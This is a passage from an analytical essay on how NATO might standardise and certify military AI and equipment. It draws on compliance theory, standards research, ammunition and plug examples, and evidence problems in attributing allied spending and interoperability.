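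Threats can also sustain only limited cooperation. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) models a tariff treaty between two states. In the model, a threat to retaliate against cheating for two periods was enough to support a tariff cut of 5%, but even permanent retaliation could not support a cut of more than about 37%. The paper's general point is that the more an agreement requires of states, the more enforcement it needs. An alliance might need little more than a reporting form to get members to run 30 trials of the vehicle-finding tool, but it would need to offer a much larger reward to get them to run 3,000 after every update.

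### Cases that fit badly

Every army gains if it can fire its allies' artillery shells, but changing to a common shell has a cost, so this is not a pure coordination problem. Fourteen allies reserved the right to deviate from the 155 mm standard. If a common shell is worth 2 to a member, but new charges, tests and firing tables cost it 3, it will keep its old design.

*Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010) describes the same problem with household plugs. Even countries with the same voltage use different plugs, and a common design would require hundreds of millions of adapters and eventually new sockets in many countries. Agreeing on a format is therefore cheapest before members have bought much equipment. Before 2022, when armies expected to fire mostly their own ammunition, a common shell may also have seemed worth less than 2.

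Members can also want a common standard but disagree about whose it should be. Suppose two members would each gain 3 from a shared format based on their own software and 1 from a shared format based on the other's. Neither would abandon a shared format once they had adopted it, but each would hold out for its own version beforehand. In *Global Communications and National Power*, Stephen Krasner argued that relative power has settled such disputes. Maven fits that description because the software came from the ally with the largest armed forces and other companies now have reasons to connect to it.

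Influence over standards can depend on organisation as well as power. Büthe and Mattli surveyed standards experts at companies in the United States and four European countries and received 1,385 responses. New proposals at the two main international standards bodies differed from American firms' existing practice more often than from European firms'. Büthe and Mattli attributed this to the way European countries usually have a single national body that informs companies early and presents one position, while several hundred American organisations compete with one another. Smaller allies can therefore gain influence by arriving early with an agreed position, but some allies have missed most meetings of NATO's standards boards.

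Drone certification fits the account badly for a different reason. Like a restraint standard, it burdens the buyer, but states enforce it on themselves without any reward from their allies because it mainly protects their own citizens. Abbott and Snidal expect whether authorities handle a standard at the national, regional or global level to depend on the scope of the problem, which here is largely national. Success with airworthiness is therefore weak evidence that armies would accept a similar rule for targeting software, which mostly endangers people abroad.

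The absence of a NATO certificate is harder to explain. Members could have ignored a certificate without penalty, so a government that did not intend to test should have had little reason to delay it. Perhaps governments feared that a voluntary certificate would later become a condition for contracts or network access. The board may also have found the work too difficult or lacked the staff.

Some lapses may not be calculated. The school of thought associated with Abram and Antonia Chayes, which Downs and colleagues were arguing against, blames most broken commitments on vague wording, limited capacity, and social or economic change. It holds that punishment does little good and that governments need help and persuasion. Several NATO practices fit this view, such as letting a member abstain from a STANAG for lack of staff. In July 2026 the alliance also held the first joint meeting of the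 officials who promote interoperability, digital change and common networks in their own countries, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Transformation Champions Align Efforts to Accelerate Digital Transformation and Improve Interoperability* (2026).

If a small ally skips the tests because it has no test range, lending it one would be more useful than excluding it from a network, which would punish it without producing any tests. But a lack of capacity doesn't explain why Denmark did not intend to meet some of its capability targets in full.

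### What should come first

Advocates of planning before standards argue that AI changes too quickly to standardise. They think an alliance should agree on the effects it needs, let members experiment, and write rules once it knows which tools work. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) warns in its discussion of governance that overly rigid controls could stifle rapid improvement. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a report for the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, describes a tension between the pressure on military buyers to move quickly and traditional purchasing.

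Their best historical example is the standard for 120 mm tank rounds, which NATO cancelled as obsolete. The standard fixed the round's dimensions, but *60,000 Untested Combinations* (ISC Defence Intelligence, 2026) reports that modern rounds work at much higher pressures, so one that is safe in a new Leopard 2A7 may be unsafe in the barrel of an older 2A4. The article comes from a trade site and names no author, so its technical details should be treated with caution.

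NATO's old ammunition rule described the product, so it became outdated when the product changed. According to ISC Defence Intelligence, countries now have to fire each type of round from each type of barrel, which is more testing than they needed under the standard. A rule about how to test, such as one on how to count false alarms, would have stayed useful for longer.

Standards can also become easier to update. A panel reported in ASPI's *Ukraine shows AI changing how coalitions fight* discussed machine-readable standards, which companies could use for repeated tests under operational conditions. Civilian experience offers some support for starting early on standards. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) lists early agreement on definitions and measurement among the lessons from nanotechnology, environmental data, telecommunications and the internet, though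 none of these four cases involved armies with secrets to protect.

Others want to make standards compulsory before members spend their larger defence budgets. The Atlantic Council warns that, without guidance, the new money may go into old platforms and approaches, "producing fragmentation at greater scale". An ally whose systems cannot connect in a crisis would be in a similar position to the fire companies that came from as far away as New York when a fire destroyed much of historic Baltimore early in the twentieth century. Büthe and Mattli recount that many of them stood idle because their hoses did not fit the city's hydrants.

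Major General Paul Lynch, the NATO intelligence official who called for a common AI model, warned in Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel* (2026) that commanders may receive conflicting intelligence reports from different allies. With a compulsory format, the commander would receive both reports but would not know which one was right. To determine that, the allies would need a common way to test the tools used to produce the reports.

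Compulsory standards also help an alliance only if all its members require the same ones. The German Marshall Fund (2026) considers at least a baseline AI standard necessary for specific military uses, but warns that conflicting legal standards could split the transatlantic market into separate pools of technology and money. If Washington required one drone architecture and the EU another, each could reduce fragmentation at home while the alliance remained divided.

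Allies could lower the stakes by standardising less. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) proposes that they agree on the software layer that applies their rules and permissions, and let each country place a different vendor's model behind it. The paper also suggests testing for dependence by checking whether a mission could continue if a supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. Sharing only this layer would protect members from depending on a single supplier such as Palantir, but they would still have to test every model.

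A narrower position, which follows from the payoff example, is to certify AI only where a failure harms someone other than the buyer. An army that buys a poor tool for sorting its own maintenance records suffers the consequences itself, so it has a strong reason to test the tool. If the tool directs artillery, much of the harm falls on civilians and allied troops, and the army has less reason to test it. An alliance could therefore leave most AI uncertified and save its scarce testers for targeting, air defence and similar uses.

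It is hard to decide which uses those are. The same vehicle-finding software could count parked trucks for a logistics officer or pick artillery targets, so a certificate would have to cover a use as well as a product. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* warns that AI can worsen the existing risks of accidents and unintended escalation, and that operators may find it hard to tell a malfunction from enemy interference. A false alarm in one member's air defences could draw the whole alliance into a crisis. On that reasoning, almost any AI connected to a weapon or a warning system would need a certificate.

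The three positions conflict less if they apply to different standards. Formats benefit most from an early mandate, because every purchase that ignores them raises the cost of changing later. Methods for measuring errors can also be mandated early. Minimum scores could shut out immature tools, so at first they might apply only to uses where other people bear the harm.

Planning can then supply the deadlines and the money. According to AFCEA, an association for military communications, Major General Jörg See, NATO's deputy head of defence planning, said interoperability used to be "a fairly high-level setting" but that this had totally changed now that the allies have real operational tasks. A plan to defend a particular region shows which units must exchange which data, so the writers of standards can use it to decide where to begin.

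There is little time to follow this order, though. In AFCEA's *NATO and EDA Eye 2030 Deadline for Cloud, AI and Emerging Technology* (2026), an American adviser at NATO described the aim of an alliance-wide cloud by 2030. If the allies agree on test methods only after the next capability targets, due in about 2029, they will probably have chosen much of their software already.

### Why cause is hard to establish

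A member that follows a standard may have wanted to do so anyway. In the payoff example, a member that gained 1.1 from its own tests instead of 0.6 would run them without any agreement, and an official report would still list it as complying. Downs and colleagues give the example of a school board member who counts the mistakes at concerts. The orchestras in one district have lost 75% of their rehearsals but make no more mistakes than those in another, so the board member concludes that rehearsals are useless. The orchestras may have switched to easier music. Governments also choose their agreements, and if they mostly agree to things that are easy for them, high compliance is weak evidence of how they would respond to a demanding rule.

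Researchers disagree about how far this undermines the case for treaties. von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, asked whether states had kept a commitment under the International Monetary Fund's treaty because it bound them or because of the conditions that had led them to sign. The reply, *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), accepts that this selection is a real problem but argues that a treaty can both attract states that are inclined to comply and hold them to their promise later. NATO's deadline for Mode 5, the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft, may have worked this way on members that already wanted to convert.

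Threats from outside the alliance may also affect members' spending. TU Darmstadt's *Turning point by increasing defense expenditures?* describes how Jens Krüger and Michael Neugart compared NATO members that border Russia or Ukraine with artificial comparison countries, built from less exposed members whose economies and military budgets had developed similarly before 2014. By 2022, the exposed members were spending about one percentage point of GDP more than their comparison countries. Both groups had made the same 2% pledge, so the pledge alone cannot explain the gap. The method does not measure the pledge's effect across the whole alliance, because every member had made it.

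American pressure is another possible cause. Founta, Kollias and Tzeremes (2025), in *You don’t Pay Your Bills You Get No Protection*, compared NATO countries' budgets under President Obama with those from 2017 to 2021, before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Average military spending rose only from 1.49% to 1.59% of GDP, but the average share of it spent on equipment rose from 14.5% to 21.5%. They see signs of a mild "Trump effect" but state that their comparison cannot establish the cause. The rise could also be a delayed result of the 2014 pledge or the seizure of Crimea, and a simple comparison of periods cannot separate three plausible causes that occurred within about three years.

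Secrecy and poor records add to the difficulty. NATO classifies its capability targets, and even its staff lack a good measure of whether forces can work together. *Measuring Interoperability Within NATO* (Deni, MacLeod and colleagues, 2025) found that the alliance grades interoperability from 0 to 3 but has no agreed format for collecting the data, so analysts struggle to compare results across years, countries or types of force. NATO's database of lessons learned contains several hundred entries on interoperability, but there is no structured way to extract them, and people mostly report what went wrong. Britain developed a measuring tool for its army and then stopped for lack of resources. The US Army has one that NATO could adapt, but Deni and colleagues concluded that the alliance may have to build its own.

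Records are likely to be worse for AI. Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline* notes that little public information exists about AI on the battlefield. The forms it describes include "shadow" use, in which units adopt tools on their own without an official programme. If a soldier runs drone images through a commercial model, there is no purchase for a defence ministry to report and no system for anyone to certify. An ally could therefore follow every instrument in the table while its units use untested AI.

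The AI cases are also very recent. No alliance has yet required members to pass a test of an AI system's accuracy before they can join, buy or receive something, so the evidence for such a condition comes from a communications network and from aircraft. Nobody has measured the quantities in the payoff example either. Testing could cost a member much more than joining a network is worth, in which case the condition would only keep members out.

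NATO could learn more from its own digital strategy, because its network rules cover the forces that members assign to the alliance but not the rest of their forces. Researchers could compare the two groups within one country, where the threat, government and defence budget are the same. If assigned headquarters upgraded sooner than similar ones under national command, the rules would be a likely reason. Members may assign their best units to NATO, so researchers would also need to know how the two groups compared before 2026. Governments would have to share their records on both groups, which many classify.
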